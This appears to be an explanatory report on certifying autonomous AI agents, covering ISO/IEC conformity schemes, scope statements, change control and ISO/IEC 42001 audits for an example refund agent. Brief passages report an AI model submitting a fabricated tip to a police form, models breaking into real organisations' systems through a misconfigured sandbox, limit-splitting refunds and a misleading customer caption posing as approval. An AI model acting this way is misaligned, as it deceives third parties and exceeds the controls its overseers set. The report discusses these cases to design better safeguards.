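# Certifying autonomous AI systems: assessing the developer, the product, or both

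## What a certificate for an autonomous AI system can attest

An autonomous AI system selects and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Software agents and automated vehicles are examples. Certification is a third party's formal statement that an organisation or a product meets stated requirements, and for an autonomous AI system it can concern either. Organisation-level assurance is an independent assessment of how a developer or operator governs its AI. It covers who is responsible for what, how staff decide that a risk is acceptable, and what records they keep. Product-level assurance is an independent assessment of one identified system, including its runtime controls, which are safeguards that act while the system is running, such as permission checks, spending limits and steps that require human approval.

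A retailer thinking of buying a customer-service agent that reads complaints, looks up orders and issues refunds would want to know whether it will pay out money it should not. Evidence that the developer is well governed suggests that this is somewhat less likely. Evidence that the agent stayed within its refund limit in testing is more direct, but it applies only to the version and settings tested. A certificate can rest on either kind of evidence or both, and the retailer cannot tell which from the word "certified" alone.

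### Who states what, and to whom

The terms come mostly from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Their joint vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 17000, defines "conformity assessment" as any demonstration that an object fulfils specified requirements (ISO, 2020). The object can be a product, service, person, organisation or some combination of these.

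Assessors begin by gathering evidence. In testing, they determine a characteristic of the object by a set procedure. In inspection, they examine the object and decide whether it conforms, using professional judgement where the requirements are general. In an audit, they collect information and objectively determine how far the object meets requirements fixed beforehand. "Evaluation", as ISO (2012) defines it in ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for product certifiers, covers planning, sampling and all the evidence-gathering up to the review of the results. AI researchers usually use the word much more narrowly, to mean running a set of test tasks on a model. People also use "audit" in different ways. In *Types of assurance in AI and the role of standards* (2021), the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) noted that they applied it both to checks against an existing standard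 and to open-ended inquiries into how a system works and what harm it might do.

After the review and the decision, attestation is the step of issuing a statement that the object fulfils the requirements. The name of the statement depends on who issues it. A developer that vouches for its own product makes a declaration. A body independent of both the developer and the users issues a certification. An accreditation body issues an accreditation, which confirms that a certification body is competent and impartial. Buyers also assess their suppliers, but ISO has no special term for the resulting statement.

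Whether an assessment counts as first-party depends more on who controls it than on who employs the assessor. An outside consultant who audits a developer's processes on its behalf and under its control is still carrying out what ISO calls a first-party activity. The same reasoning would apply to outside testers whom a developer hires and directs, whatever their reputation.

The certification body issues the certificate to its client, normally the developer, who also pays the fees. Most of the people who rely on the certificate are customers, public authorities and consumers. The draft second edition of ISO/IEC 17067, the guide to designing certification schemes, notes that a certificate does not by itself give them any contractual or legal guarantee (ISO, 2025). The draft also distinguishes test results from certification, which readers of certificates tend to confuse. A laboratory's results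 apply only to the items it tested, while a certificate can cover the entire object, including everything that nobody tested. That wider coverage depends on the certification body's decision that the sample justifies it.

A buyer checking an accreditation will still find references to the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), which stopped operating on 1 January 2026. Its archived pages, including *What is certification?* (2021), refer readers to Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated.

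### Two objects, two kinds of certifier

A management system is the set of policies, roles, processes and records by which an organisation directs an activity. Bodies that certify management systems work under ISO/IEC 17021-1, and bodies that certify products, processes and services work under ISO/IEC 17065. *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), the distributor iTeh's edition of a technical report by the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, applies the same division to AI, with further standards for inspection (ISO/IEC 17020) and laboratory testing (ISO/IEC 17025). The CEN and CENELEC committee prefers ISO/IEC 17065 for third-party assessment of systems that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk.

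ISO lists computer programs and services among its categories of product, so the refund agent qualifies as a product whether its developer sells it as a program or rents it out by subscription. A buyer should first read the scope of the product certificate, which has to identify the product, the scheme, and the standards, with their dates, against which the certifier judged the product.

The scope of a management-system certificate is easier to misread. Lagonsin (2026), in *Suprema wins AI governance certification for access control*, reported that Suprema, a maker of biometric door-entry equipment, had obtained certification to ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. The certified scope covers the AI in two named product series and a named software platform. But the auditors examined policies, accountability structures, risk controls and oversight practices, and the standard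 concerns how the organisation governs AI, not how well any one product performs. Someone who sees a fingerprint reader named on the certificate could easily, but wrongly, take the certificate as evidence of how often the device admits the wrong person.

### Product schemes that also audit the producer

Certifiers of ordinary goods have long combined assessments of the supplier and the product. ISO observed in 2012 that some product schemes start by testing the product and assessing the supplier's quality management system, then continue with surveillance, the certifier's checks between the award of a certificate and its renewal. Other schemes rely on testing alone. The draft of ISO/IEC 17067 sorts the common arrangements into numbered types, which differ mainly in what the certifier does after the award.

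| Type | What the certifier assesses first | What it checks afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | One or more samples of a product type | Nothing |
| 1b | A whole batch, by testing some or all of it | Nothing |
| 2 | Samples of the product | Samples from the market |
| 3 | Samples of the product | Samples from the factory, and the production process |
| 4 | Samples of the product | Samples from factory, market or both, and the production process |
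| 5 | Samples of the product, plus the management system if later checks will include it | Samples from factory, market or both, with the production process, the management system, or both |
| 6 | A service or process | The management system, and the service or process itself |

A type 1a certificate is the weakest of these for anyone buying later, because it covers the type that the certifier examined but no item produced afterwards. The certifier may let the manufacturer use it as the basis for declaring that later items conform, but that declaration is the manufacturer's own claim. Similarly, a one-off test of an AI agent covers only the version tested.

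ISO describes type 5 as an often-used and well-tried model, and it is the usual precedent for certifying developer and product together. However, a type 5 scheme may assess the production process without ever auditing the management system, so type 5 certification alone does not show what the certifier examined. Type 6 is probably the closer match for an agent that runs on its developer's servers, because customers receive a continuing service and there is no stock to sample. Type 6 surveillance should include periodic audits of the management system and periodic assessment of the service.

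Both underlying standards are close to new editions. ISO lists the second edition of ISO/IEC 17067 as a final draft awaiting approval, and the German standards institute, DIN (2026), took comments on a final draft of ISO/IEC 17065 until 28 October.

### The draft standard for AI schemes

None of those scheme types was written for AI, so ISO and IEC are drafting a supplement, ISO/IEC 42007. The American standards body ANSI proposed it in June 2024. The proposal (ISO, 2024) contrasts management-system certification, which focuses on the organisation, with product certification, which focuses on specific AI systems, and names types 5 and 6 among its foundations. The supplement will offer guidance to people who design schemes, but nobody will be able to certify an agent to it.

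An early outline, ISO's *High-level framework and guidance for the development of conformity assessment schemes* (2024), listed 25 properties that a scheme might cover, including accuracy, controllability, predictability, safety and verifiability. Some commenters objected that assessing all of them would take too long. The drafters replied that a scheme owner would pick a few, and that any property that nobody could make into a measurable requirement would probably have to be dropped.

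The outline also used the term "joint certification" for a scheme that certifies both the AI system as a product and, using ISO/IEC 42001, the management system of the organisation behind it. Reviewers split four ways. Some thought this combination was the strongest basis for trust. Others saw no need for a new label, since many product schemes already assess management systems. A third group rejected any reliance on management systems, because the organisation sets its own objectives and does its own risk assessment, and these may fall short of what outsiders would accept. A fourth view was that ISO/IEC 42001 was too prominent in a document that should stay flexible, particularly given the EU's own requirements.

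The second group is right about the history. The drafters answered that existing type 5 and type 6 schemes may only note that the producer holds a management-system certificate, whereas a joint scheme would have the product evaluators focus on the controls that the management-system standard calls for. This also partly answers the third objection, provided the evaluators test the controls. If they only confirm that the developer holds a management-system certificate, they don't examine the developer's own idea of acceptable risk.

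A committee draft has since gone to ballot, which opened on 20 November 2025 according to ISS's *ISO/IEC CD 42007* (2025), the Serbian standards institute's record of the project. DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 42007* (2026), the German entry for the following draft, gives 3 November 2026 as the end of public enquiry. ISO's catalogue page lists the document as being in the enquiry phase and shows no result. DAkkS, the German accreditation body, whose digitisation specialist leads the project, expects publication in late 2027. Until then, a scheme owner can borrow from the draft but cannot claim conformity with a finished standard, and the treatment of joint certification may still change.

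### A control on paper and a control in use

A certifier can assess a control's design effectiveness and its operating effectiveness, whether it is certifying the developer, the product, or both. Design effectiveness means that the control would meet its purpose if it worked as described. Operating effectiveness means that the control did work as described throughout a stated period of real use.

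Suppose a company forbids any payment above £10,000 until a second manager has approved it. An auditor judges the design of this control by reading the rule, checking the payment software's settings and asking whether they would stop one dishonest employee. They might not, because the employee could split an £18,000 invoice into two of £9,000. The auditor judges the control's operation by sampling the year's payments above £10,000 and looking for a second approval dated before each payment. The approvals for August might be missing because the second manager was on holiday and a colleague switched the check off.

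Neither finding can replace the other. If the employee splits the invoices, every payment above the threshold may carry its second approval, and the control will have a perfect operating record while failing at its purpose. An auditor can assess a design in a day from documents and a demonstration, but needs records from the whole period to reach a conclusion about operation. A type 1a certificate can support the claim that a control is well designed and worked on the day of the test, but not a claim about the following six months. The same holds at the level of the organisation, where an auditor can learn little from a written procedure for approving new AI systems about whether staff followed it in March.

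### Why autonomy makes certification harder

Certifiers built their methods around products like kettles. A certified kettle switches itself off when the water boils, wherever and whenever it is used, and the next kettle off the line is nearly identical. An autonomous AI system differs from such products in several ways.

An autonomous AI system chooses its actions at run time. When a customer complains, a refund agent decides which records to open, which tools to call, in what order, and how much to pay. Testers cannot list every possible sequence beforehand, so requirements about the exact steps are not much use. Limits are more promising, and ISO advises scheme designers to write requirements as results or outcomes with limiting values. For example, "no refund above £100 without human approval" can be tested whatever steps the agent takes. Such a limit still needs careful design, because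 an agent could issue twenty £90 refunds to one customer without breaking it.

The agent's behaviour also depends on its configuration and permissions, as well as the underlying model. One retailer may let the agent propose refunds for a clerk to confirm. Another may let the same agent pay out £5,000 and edit customers' bank details. Both have bought the same version of the same product, but a test of the first installation gives very little information about the second. A tested sample therefore doesn't represent later installations, because identical copies of the software can have different permissions.

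The agent's outputs also vary between runs. It may refuse a fraudulent request on Monday and grant the same request on Tuesday, even if nothing has changed. If it wrongly grants such a request once in 200 attempts, a tester who tries 20 times has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no failure. Passing a test once is therefore almost no evidence that the agent is reliable, although it would be good evidence for a simple product such as a kettle.

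Finally, components can change without a new product release. A model supplier may update the model behind its interface, the retailer may rewrite the agent's instructions, or another team may alter a database that the agent consults. ISO says a certifier can, for example, require its client to report changes to the certified product, but a developer cannot report a change that its own supplier did not mention. The draft of ISO/IEC 17067 partly addresses this problem by having scheme owners set out how far an object may change before it needs a new assessment. It also allows continuous surveillance through automated monitoring as well as periodic visits.

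All of this makes it hard to specify what the certificate covers. BSI's *ISO/IEC NP 26741*, the British standards body's notice of a proposed companion to ISO/IEC 42007, says AI systems need their own form of description because of their adaptive behaviour, their probabilistic outputs and the interplay of models, data, software and surroundings. ISO/IEC 42007 does not provide one. According to the proposal, descriptions already differ in structure, terminology and level of detail, which makes it difficult to plan an assessment or compare its outcome with another certifier's. Two competent bodies could assess the same refund agent today, one including the payment tool and the other excluding it, and issue certificates that look alike.

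## Defining what is certified and which changes reopen the certificate

The scope statement should define the system boundary, meaning the components that the assessors treated as one system, and the operating envelope, meaning the tasks, users, data, tools, limits and conditions within which the system may act. Two competent certifiers can disagree about whether a refund agent includes its payment tool, and that is acceptable if each records its decision in the scope statement, where a buyer will see it.

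### Writing the scope

*Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) lists what belongs inside the boundary, including the model and its version, instructions, data sources, memory, tools, credentials, permissions, sub-agents, human approval points, limits, monitoring and the production environment. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) wrote it in response to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system. AIUC is a start-up that owns AIUC-1, a private standard for agents, and it declares a commercial interest in third-party assurance.

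To apply the list to the refund agent, suppose the retailer uses one called RefundDesk to handle 100,000 refund requests a month. A software company develops RefundDesk and rents the underlying model from a third company. A weak scope statement would read: "RefundDesk, an AI agent for customer service, including its safety controls." That statement would still be true even if the retailer gave the agent a tool for editing customers' bank details. A sound statement would look more like this:

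| Item | Entry for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Product and deployment | RefundDesk 4.2 in the retailer's UK production account |
| Task and users | Refund requests on UK orders from logged-in customers; no business accounts |
| Model | The provider's version dated 3 September 2026, with automatic updates off |
| Instructions | System prompt 31 and refund policy 12 |
| Data sources | Order records and delivery tracking (read only); the customer's messages and photographs |
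| Memory | The current conversation only |
| Tools | Order look-up, refund payment and reply to customer; no others |
| Credentials and permissions | The agent's own account, which can refund only to the original payment card |
| Sub-agents | One fraud-scoring agent, which cannot pay |
| Human approval | A member of staff approves any refund that exceeds a limit |
| Limits without approval | £100 per refund, £150 per customer in 30 days and £100,000 a day in total; the payment service enforces all three |
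| Monitoring and stopping | An alert at £80,000 a day; duty staff can suspend payments |

The entry on limits names the component that enforces them, because a limit that exists only in the agent's instructions depends on the model following it. If the payment service enforces the limit, a request to pay £5,000 fails whatever the model does. The cap on the daily total matters because the agent handles about 3,300 requests a day. Without it, a fault that made the agent pay £100 on every request would cost about £330,000 a day.

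The tools entry ends with "no others" because a list of permitted actions, if software enforces it, rules out actions that the writer of a list of prohibitions might not think of. *Safe, as They See It* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a case in which Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on random web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms in general. On a page about an unsolved killing, the model filled in the Philadelphia police's tip form with an invented sighting, and only a spam filter kept the tip from investigators.

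Assessors also need to check the entries against the running system. Brinsa describes cybersecurity tests in which Anthropic's models had been told they had no internet access. A partner's misconfiguration gave them access, and three models got into real organisations' systems. A scope statement copied from the design documents would have described the environment incorrectly.

### Why a test of the model does not cover the deployment

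The model provider's own test results could save the developer time, but they are not enough to certify the agent, because the model only produces a request to use a tool. Whether money moves depends on the payment service, the permissions on the agent's account and the staff who approve large refunds, and the provider tests the model without any of these. With the limits in the table, a fairly careless model can lose the retailer £100,000 in a day, but a much better model could lose more than that in an afternoon if it had no limits and had access to bank details.

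Data sources create a similar gap. A customer can upload a photograph of a broken lamp and state in the caption that a manager has already approved the refund. Whether the agent treats the caption as a real approval depends on the model, on how the developer labels customer material in the instructions, and on whether the agent can look up actual approvals.

AIUC states that assessing the foundation model alone cannot show whether a configured deployment has appropriate controls. It gives no measurements to support this, and it sells assessments of deployed systems, but the conclusion follows because a deployment includes more than the model.

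Model tests are still useful for choosing a model and for deciding where to test the whole system hardest. Even for these uses, the reader needs to know the test conditions, because *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) argues that even a technically rigorous evaluation can give little insight if the reporting is selective or unclear.

### Three companies, one agent

The retailer, the developer and the model provider each control some of the entries in the table. The model provider can answer for the model version and for giving notice before changing or withdrawing it. The developer can answer for the instructions, the tool connections, the default limits and the agent's logs. The retailer answers for the permissions it grants, the limits it sets and the staff who approve refunds.

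Existing guidance places much of the responsibility on the last company in the supply chain. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) makes the customer responsible for designing, implementing and enforcing controls on security, privacy and compliance risks within its own organisation. AIUC similarly holds that a bank or insurer can use a supplier's certificate to inform its decision to deploy, but makes that decision itself and stays accountable for it.

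Accountability is of limited use to a retailer that does not know what has changed upstream. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) points out that the EU's AI Act barely addresses how companies in the chain should tell each other about modifications. A company that modifies another's system appears to have no direct duty to notify the original provider, and a provider with thousands of customers may have no practical way to find out. Their contracts therefore have to require each company to notify the other of changes, and a certifier should ask to see those clauses.

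The developer normally holds the certificate, which is awkward because the retailer controls several of the entries. One answer is to certify a single deployment and make the retailer a party to the agreement. Another is to certify the product for a range of settings, such as any refund limit up to £100 with no tools beyond the three in the table. A retailer that sets a limit of £500 is then using the product in an uncertified configuration. Developers with hundreds of customers will probably want the second arrangement, which is reasonable if the assessors test the product at the least restrictive settings in the range, not just at the defaults.

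### Autonomy certificates

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) would reduce a large part of the operating envelope to a single number. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and distinguishes five levels by the user's role. At level 1 the user does the work and the agent helps on request. At level 2 they collaborate, and at level 3 the agent leads but consults the user. At level 4 the agent involves the user only when it is stuck or needs approval for a consequential action. At level 5 the user can only watch and press an emergency stop.

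An autonomy certificate would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent can operate, given its technical specifications (such as its model, prompts and tools) and its environment. The issuer could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a non-profit evaluator such as METR, or a company. The developer would supply a working agent and an "autonomy case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the agent behaves at the stated level and no higher. This is adapted from the safety case, which is the same kind of argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The issuer would run private tests before deciding. Other developers and agents could read the certificate in the agent's metadata. A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would then have to repeat the procedure, which would be quicker for a minor update.

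Feng and colleagues acknowledge that there is still no way to measure an agent's level of autonomy. They sketch an "assisted evaluation", in which testers first run the agent on a set of tasks with no user. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, the testers add approvals, then consultation, and so on until it passes. The least user involvement it needs to pass determines its level. But an agent can need help either because its designer made it stop and ask or because it is not very good. Both agents would get the same low level, though only the first has a control, and switching to a better model might be enough to raise the second agent's level. This is hard to reconcile with Feng and colleagues' argument that autonomy is a design choice separate from capability.

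The refund agent exposes two more gaps. The paper defines the user as whoever makes the initial request, which here is the customer, and customers approving their own refunds is no safeguard. The levels make sense only if the retailer's staff are treated as the user. RefundDesk is then at level 4, whether staff approve refunds above £100 or only those above £5,000. The paper treats an agent's powers, which it calls agency, separately from its autonomy, so this is more a limit on what a buyer can learn from the level than an error. An autonomy level could be a useful addition to the scope statement, but the statement would still need its lines on tools, permissions and money.

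### Who decides what counts as the agent

In most of these arrangements the vendor proposes the scope. Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, objects to this in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. He writes that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one, which one to submit, and which tools, data flows and deployment context to include. A vendor could submit a version of its agent that only answers questions and sell a version that pays refunds. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered. If the scope is given only as "the agent", he expects that it usually won't cover what the buyer's organisation uses.

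AIUC has since offered a partial answer. Its 2026 submission defines an AI agent as software that pursues a goal set from outside and can, with some autonomy, select, sequence and execute actions. It defines an "agentic system" as one or more agents together with everything around them, including tools, permissions, memory and human oversight. The company also says AIUC-1 scoping depends on capabilities, architecture and deployment context. However, it proposed the two definitions for the FSB's glossary, and a definition does not stop a vendor from choosing its safest agent for certification. Schellman, an auditing firm accredited by AIUC, says organisations with several agents typically start with the highest-risk ones, which is the right default, but Schellman is describing usual practice rather than a requirement.

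Public announcements don't tell a buyer exactly what was certified. According to IT Brief New Zealand, the certified scope for the software company UiPath included "Intelligent Extraction Processing, Agents, and Autopilot". These product names don't show which tools or permissions the assessors tested. The audit report may well be more specific, so the buyer should ask for it. A scheme owner could also require certifiers to publish a table like the one above with every certificate, leaving out sensitive details.

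### Which changes are material

A precise scope goes out of date quickly. Certifiers of organisations handle this by requiring them to report relevant changes. AACI's *Changes that affect the certificate*, for example, requires the certified organisation to report changes that may affect the certificate's scope or validity, and AACI then reviews their nature and impact. This works for changes such as a new site or a merger, but a developer may edit an agent's instructions every week, and filing a notice each time would be burdensome.

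AIUC counts a change as material if it could reasonably alter the risk, the effectiveness of a control, the operating envelope or an earlier assurance conclusion. Its list of triggers follows the scope statement closely:

- the model, its version, provider, fine-tuning or safety settings
- instructions, routing, retrieval sources and guardrails
- data sources, their sensitivity, and the mix of data in production
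- tools, connected systems and the ability to run code
- credentials, permissions, spending authority and approval thresholds
- memory, autonomy, planning horizon and delegation to other agents
- monitoring, logging, recovery and human oversight
- hosting, supply chain and critical suppliers
- scale, geography, customer groups and intended use
- new threats, incidents and near misses, worsening performance, and newly identified capabilities

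The changes in the last group are events and discoveries, not decisions by the certificate holder, so a scheme that asks holders to report only their own modifications will miss them. The clearest case is Brinsa's example of a supposedly contained agent that turns out to be able to reach the open internet. The approval should reopen even though the model is the same.

The list covers almost any change, so the definition has to exclude those that don't matter to the risk. Correcting a spelling mistake in RefundDesk's reply template and deleting the sentence that tells it to check delivery tracking are both edits to the instructions, but only the second could reasonably alter the risk. The developer will make that judgement first, and it has an interest in finding changes immaterial. To check its judgements, a certifier can require a log of every change, including those the developer dismissed,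 and examine a sample at each surveillance visit.

A material change does not always require a full reassessment. AIUC recommends that the institution map each change to the risks, controls, tests and approvals it affects. It generally prefers a targeted reassessment to a full one, provided that someone can show which parts are unaffected. EU product rules work similarly. Schnurr notes that a substantially modified product needs a new conformity assessment, but the manufacturer need not repeat tests on aspects that the modification does not affect.

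That proviso is harder to meet for an AI agent than for a machine. A new model can alter every decision the agent makes, so the developer cannot show that any part of its judgement is unchanged. But the payment service's code and settings stay the same whichever model sends the request. Developers who put their important limits outside the model therefore get stronger limits and cheaper reassessments.

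Small changes can also add up. A retailer that raises its refund limit by £10 a month will have more than doubled it within a year, though no single increase looks important. Schnurr suggests checking periodically whether a series of minor updates has become a substantial modification, but warns that this would add to the compliance burden. For an agent that moves money, the check seems worth the added burden. The assessor would compare the current configuration with the one in the scope statement, not with last month's.

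### Changes agreed in advance

Some changes are predictable enough for the certifier to assess before they happen. The best-known example is the predetermined change control plan, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise together with a medical device. Under the FDA's guidance for AI-enabled devices, the manufacturer should describe the modifications it plans to make, set out how it will develop, validate and introduce them, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those modifications without a new submission each time. This exemption doesn't apply to a change that falls outside the plan's terms or fails its tests.

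The AI Act reaches a similar result through its definition of "substantial modification", which applies to systems it classes as high-risk. According to Schnurr, a change is substantial if it was not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment and either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or modifies the purpose for which the system was assessed. The modified system counts as new and needs a new assessment. If another company made the change, that company becomes the provider, and the original provider must normally cooperate by supplying information and technical access.

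Schnurr tests the rule on a retailer that buys a system for ranking job applicants. The retailer's staff start using it to judge existing employees for promotion, feed it performance reviews and add analysis of video recordings. That is probably a substantial modification unless the first assessment anticipated it. Other cases are less clear:

- The retailer applies the system to every job it advertises, not only entry-level ones.
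- It retrains the system on the latest twelve months of applications, and performance shifts slightly between demographic groups.
- It lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using the settings screen that the vendor supplied.
- The vendor replaces the underlying model, and accuracy changes significantly.

In several of these cases, whether a change reopens the certificate depends on what the first assessment covered. Schnurr observes that this gives providers a strategic choice about how broadly to define its scope. A provider that tries to cover every future change with a phrase such as "we may adopt newer models" has not identified any particular change. A certifier should accept a planned change only if the plan sets a boundary, a test and a pass mark for it, and states how the provider will reverse the change if it fails.

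Even a well-planned change to one system can cause problems in others that depend on it. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital's risk-scoring system gets an update within its change plan and becomes more accurate for elderly patients. A separate ward monitor uses those scores to set its alarm thresholds. The monitor may now perform worse, even though it hasn't changed, because its makers validated it on the old scores. For this reason, the refund agent's scope includes the fraud-scoring agent, and an update to either should prompt a test of both together.

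The law is still changing. When Schnurr wrote in June 2026, the European Commission had not yet issued its guidelines on substantial modification. A regulation of 8 July then amended the Act, and Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks up the new text. The Act already applies in part and takes full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). An ordinary refund agent probably falls outside the high-risk categories, so its certifier would be applying the Act's test voluntarily.

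### A new model and a higher limit

Suppose RefundDesk's developer wants to adopt a new version of the provider's model. In the same week, the retailer asks to raise the limit on unapproved refunds from £100 to £250 because its staff want to approve fewer claims. The certificate's change plan allows newer models from the same provider if the agent passes the original acceptance tests again, but it doesn't allow any change to the limits.

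The model update falls within the plan, so a targeted reassessment is enough. The developer reruns the tests on refund decisions, fraudulent requests, misleading customer material and the use of each tool. It uses configuration records to show that the payment service, the agent's account and the approval screen have not changed. It should still run a short test of the limits, since a new model may try sequences of actions that the old one never did, such as splitting a large refund into several small ones.

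The higher limit takes the agent outside its operating envelope. AIUC would therefore have the deploying company revisit its decision to deploy and the assurance conclusion before the expanded use begins. Suppose 4,000 of the 100,000 monthly requests are for more than £100, and 3,000 of those are for £250 or less. Staff used to decide those 3,000, and the agent now will. If they average £160, the agent gains sole authority over claims worth about £480,000 a month. The earlier tests showed only that the agent passed such requests to a person, so the assessors need new tests of how well it decides refunds between £100 and £250. Those tests need to include more determined fraud, since a successful lie is now worth more.

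The retailer may have missed that the payment service also limits each customer to £150 in 30 days without approval, so a £200 refund would still go to staff. The retailer will have to raise that limit too, which weakens the protection against repeated small claims. The newly automatic refunds would also use up to £16,000 a day of the £100,000 total. The retailer's largest possible daily loss goes up only if it raises that total as well.

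The two changes should not go live together. If refund losses rose the following month, it would be hard to tell whether the new model or the new limit was responsible. The developer can first run the new model at the old limit for a few weeks, while staff still decide the larger claims. The model can record what it would have paid on each claim between £100 and £250, and the assessors can compare its answers with the staff's decisions. The certifier then issues an amended scope that states the new model version and limits, and the date from which they apply. If the retailer instead raises the limit itself on the settings screen and tells no one, the developer's certificate for RefundDesk will remain valid but won't cover the agent paying this retailer's refunds.

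## Auditing the developer's management system

Whether RefundDesk's developer would notice that a retailer had raised its refund limit depends on how the developer runs its business, in particular whether anyone there reviews customers' settings. When the developer seeks certification to ISO/IEC 42001, an auditor can examine whether someone does this and what that person can do about a bad setting.

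### What the developer prepares

The developer first decides which parts of its business to submit for audit. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024), an identical national edition of the standard, lets an organisation set the boundaries of its management system as long as it documents them. *Customer Guidance and Gap Analysis*, written by the British certification body ISOQAR for its clients, recommends a scope statement that names the company's role, its activities and the limits of its AI use. One of ISOQAR's model statements covers a single AI platform and the project team that develops it.

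A developer with twelve AI products could apparently certify its management of only one, RefundDesk. The certifier has to check that the certification's scope covers every significant process and risk relevant to the AI system. That should stop the developer from leaving out RefundDesk's connection to the payment service, but it can still leave out the other eleven products.

The developer then assesses the risks. It sets criteria for acceptable and unacceptable risks, estimates each risk's likelihood and its effects on the company, individuals and society, and compares the results with the criteria. Suppose it decides that no single fault may cost a retailer more than £100,000 a day. An agent that paid £100 on every request would exceed that limit, so the developer has to treat the risk, for example with a daily cap.

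The standard also requires an impact assessment, which focuses on people outside the company and covers foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. For example, a refund agent that rejects claims because they are written in poor English may save the retailer money, so a developer that looked only at commercial losses would miss the harm to customers.

The developer then chooses its controls. Annex A of the standard lists 38 reference controls, including a way for staff to report concerns, criteria for testing, monitoring in use and checks on suppliers. The developer compares its choices with the list to find omissions, and adds any controls it needs that the list lacks, such as a spending limit. It records its choices in a "statement of applicability", with reasons for including or excluding each control. Finally, a designated manager approves the plan for treating the risks and accepts any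 remaining risk.

### Who audits, and for how long

ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025) adds requirements for AI to the general rules in ISO/IEC 17021-1. Each auditor needs university-level education or training, four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year of work related to AI systems. Auditors also need 24 hours of relevant training and must have completed ten audit days or three management-system audits in the past five years. The team as a whole must know the technical fields in scope and all the Annex A controls, and be able to trace signs of serious harm to the part of the management system responsible.

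One year is not much preparation for judging an agent that moves money, and the selection criteria do not require experience in testing or attacking such an agent. Lead auditors normally need experience from three ISO/IEC 42001 audits, but during a transition period of up to two years after the year of publication, three information-security audits can count instead. A buyer who wants to know how much the lead auditor knows about AI should therefore ask which kind of audit the experience came from.

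ISO also tightened the rules on conflicts of interest. A certifier may not advise its client on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, and may not perform the client's internal audits under another name. It may point out opportunities for improvement but may not recommend specific solutions.

The length of the audit depends largely on how many people work on AI. Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*, an audit firm's guide, reproduces figures that it attributes to ISO/IEC 42006:

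| People in scope | AI developer or provider | AI producer (whole life cycle) | Several roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 3.5 auditor days | 5 | 6.5 |
| 26–45 | 6 | 8.5 | 11.5 |
| 126–175 | 9 | 13 | 17.5 |

The headcount includes contractors and part-time staff, converted to full-time equivalents. Certifiers must also consider complexity and risk when they set the audit time, but the starting figure is the same whether forty people run one agent or twelve.

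### From the first review to renewal

NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), the checklist that India's accreditation board uses to assess certifiers, sets out the procedure. In stage 1, the auditors study the design of the management system and judge whether the developer is ready. They might find that the statement of applicability includes monitoring but nobody has written a procedure for it. The certifier reviews the auditors' report before starting stage 2, and may postpone or cancel that stage if the report shows a serious gap.

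In stage 2, the auditors look for evidence that the management system works in practice and that the developer follows its policies. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Lessons Learned from Auditing and Implementing the Framework*, this stage typically takes one to three weeks, depending on the scope.

Suppose the developer's rules require its risk officer to approve every release, and the auditors find that the officer approved three of eight releases only after launch. They record a nonconformity, which is a failure to meet a requirement, and cite the three records as evidence. They may not suggest the cause or the remedy. The developer has to find the cause itself (perhaps the officer was on leave and had no deputy) and propose a correction.

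A nonconformity is major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results. The certifier must verify that a major nonconformity has been corrected before it grants the certificate. If it can't do so within six months of the end of stage 2, it has to repeat that stage. For a minor nonconformity, the certifier only needs to accept the developer's plan for correcting it, so a developer can hold a new certificate before it has corrected all its known faults. The people who carried out the audit must not make the certification decision.

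The certificate lasts three years. The first surveillance audit takes place within 12 months of the certification decision, and there must be at least one in each calendar year until renewal. Every surveillance audit covers internal audits, management reviews, earlier nonconformities, complaints, operational control and changes. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, a surveillance audit takes a third as long as the initial audit, and auditors often sample the Annex A controls rather than checking all those in scope, as they do in the initial audit. In the third year, the auditors examine the whole management system again.

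The developer must promptly report certain changes between visits. NABCB's examples include changes to ownership, key managers, sites and major processes. A new model for RefundDesk is not among them, so the developer's certificate can normally continue after a model change, even though a product certificate would require reassessment.

The certifier must suspend the certificate if the developer persistently or seriously fails to meet the requirements, or refuses a surveillance audit. If the developer does not resolve the problem in time, the certifier withdraws the certificate or reduces its scope.

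### What each kind of evidence can prove

Auditors gather information by interviewing people, observing work, and reviewing documents and records. They need different kinds of evidence to answer different questions, and a developer may have plenty of one kind but very little of another.

| Evidence | What the auditor does with it | What it can prove |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | Checks their content and approval, then looks for decisions that applied them | Management adopted the rules. Only the decisions show that anyone used them. |
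| Risk register | Recalculates a few scores from the developer's criteria and finds out who accepted the remaining risk | The developer knew about a risk and someone took responsibility for it. The register cannot prove its own completeness. |
| Impact assessments | Compares their dates with release dates and looks for a design change that resulted | Staff considered harm to outsiders in time to act on it. They may still have misjudged it. |
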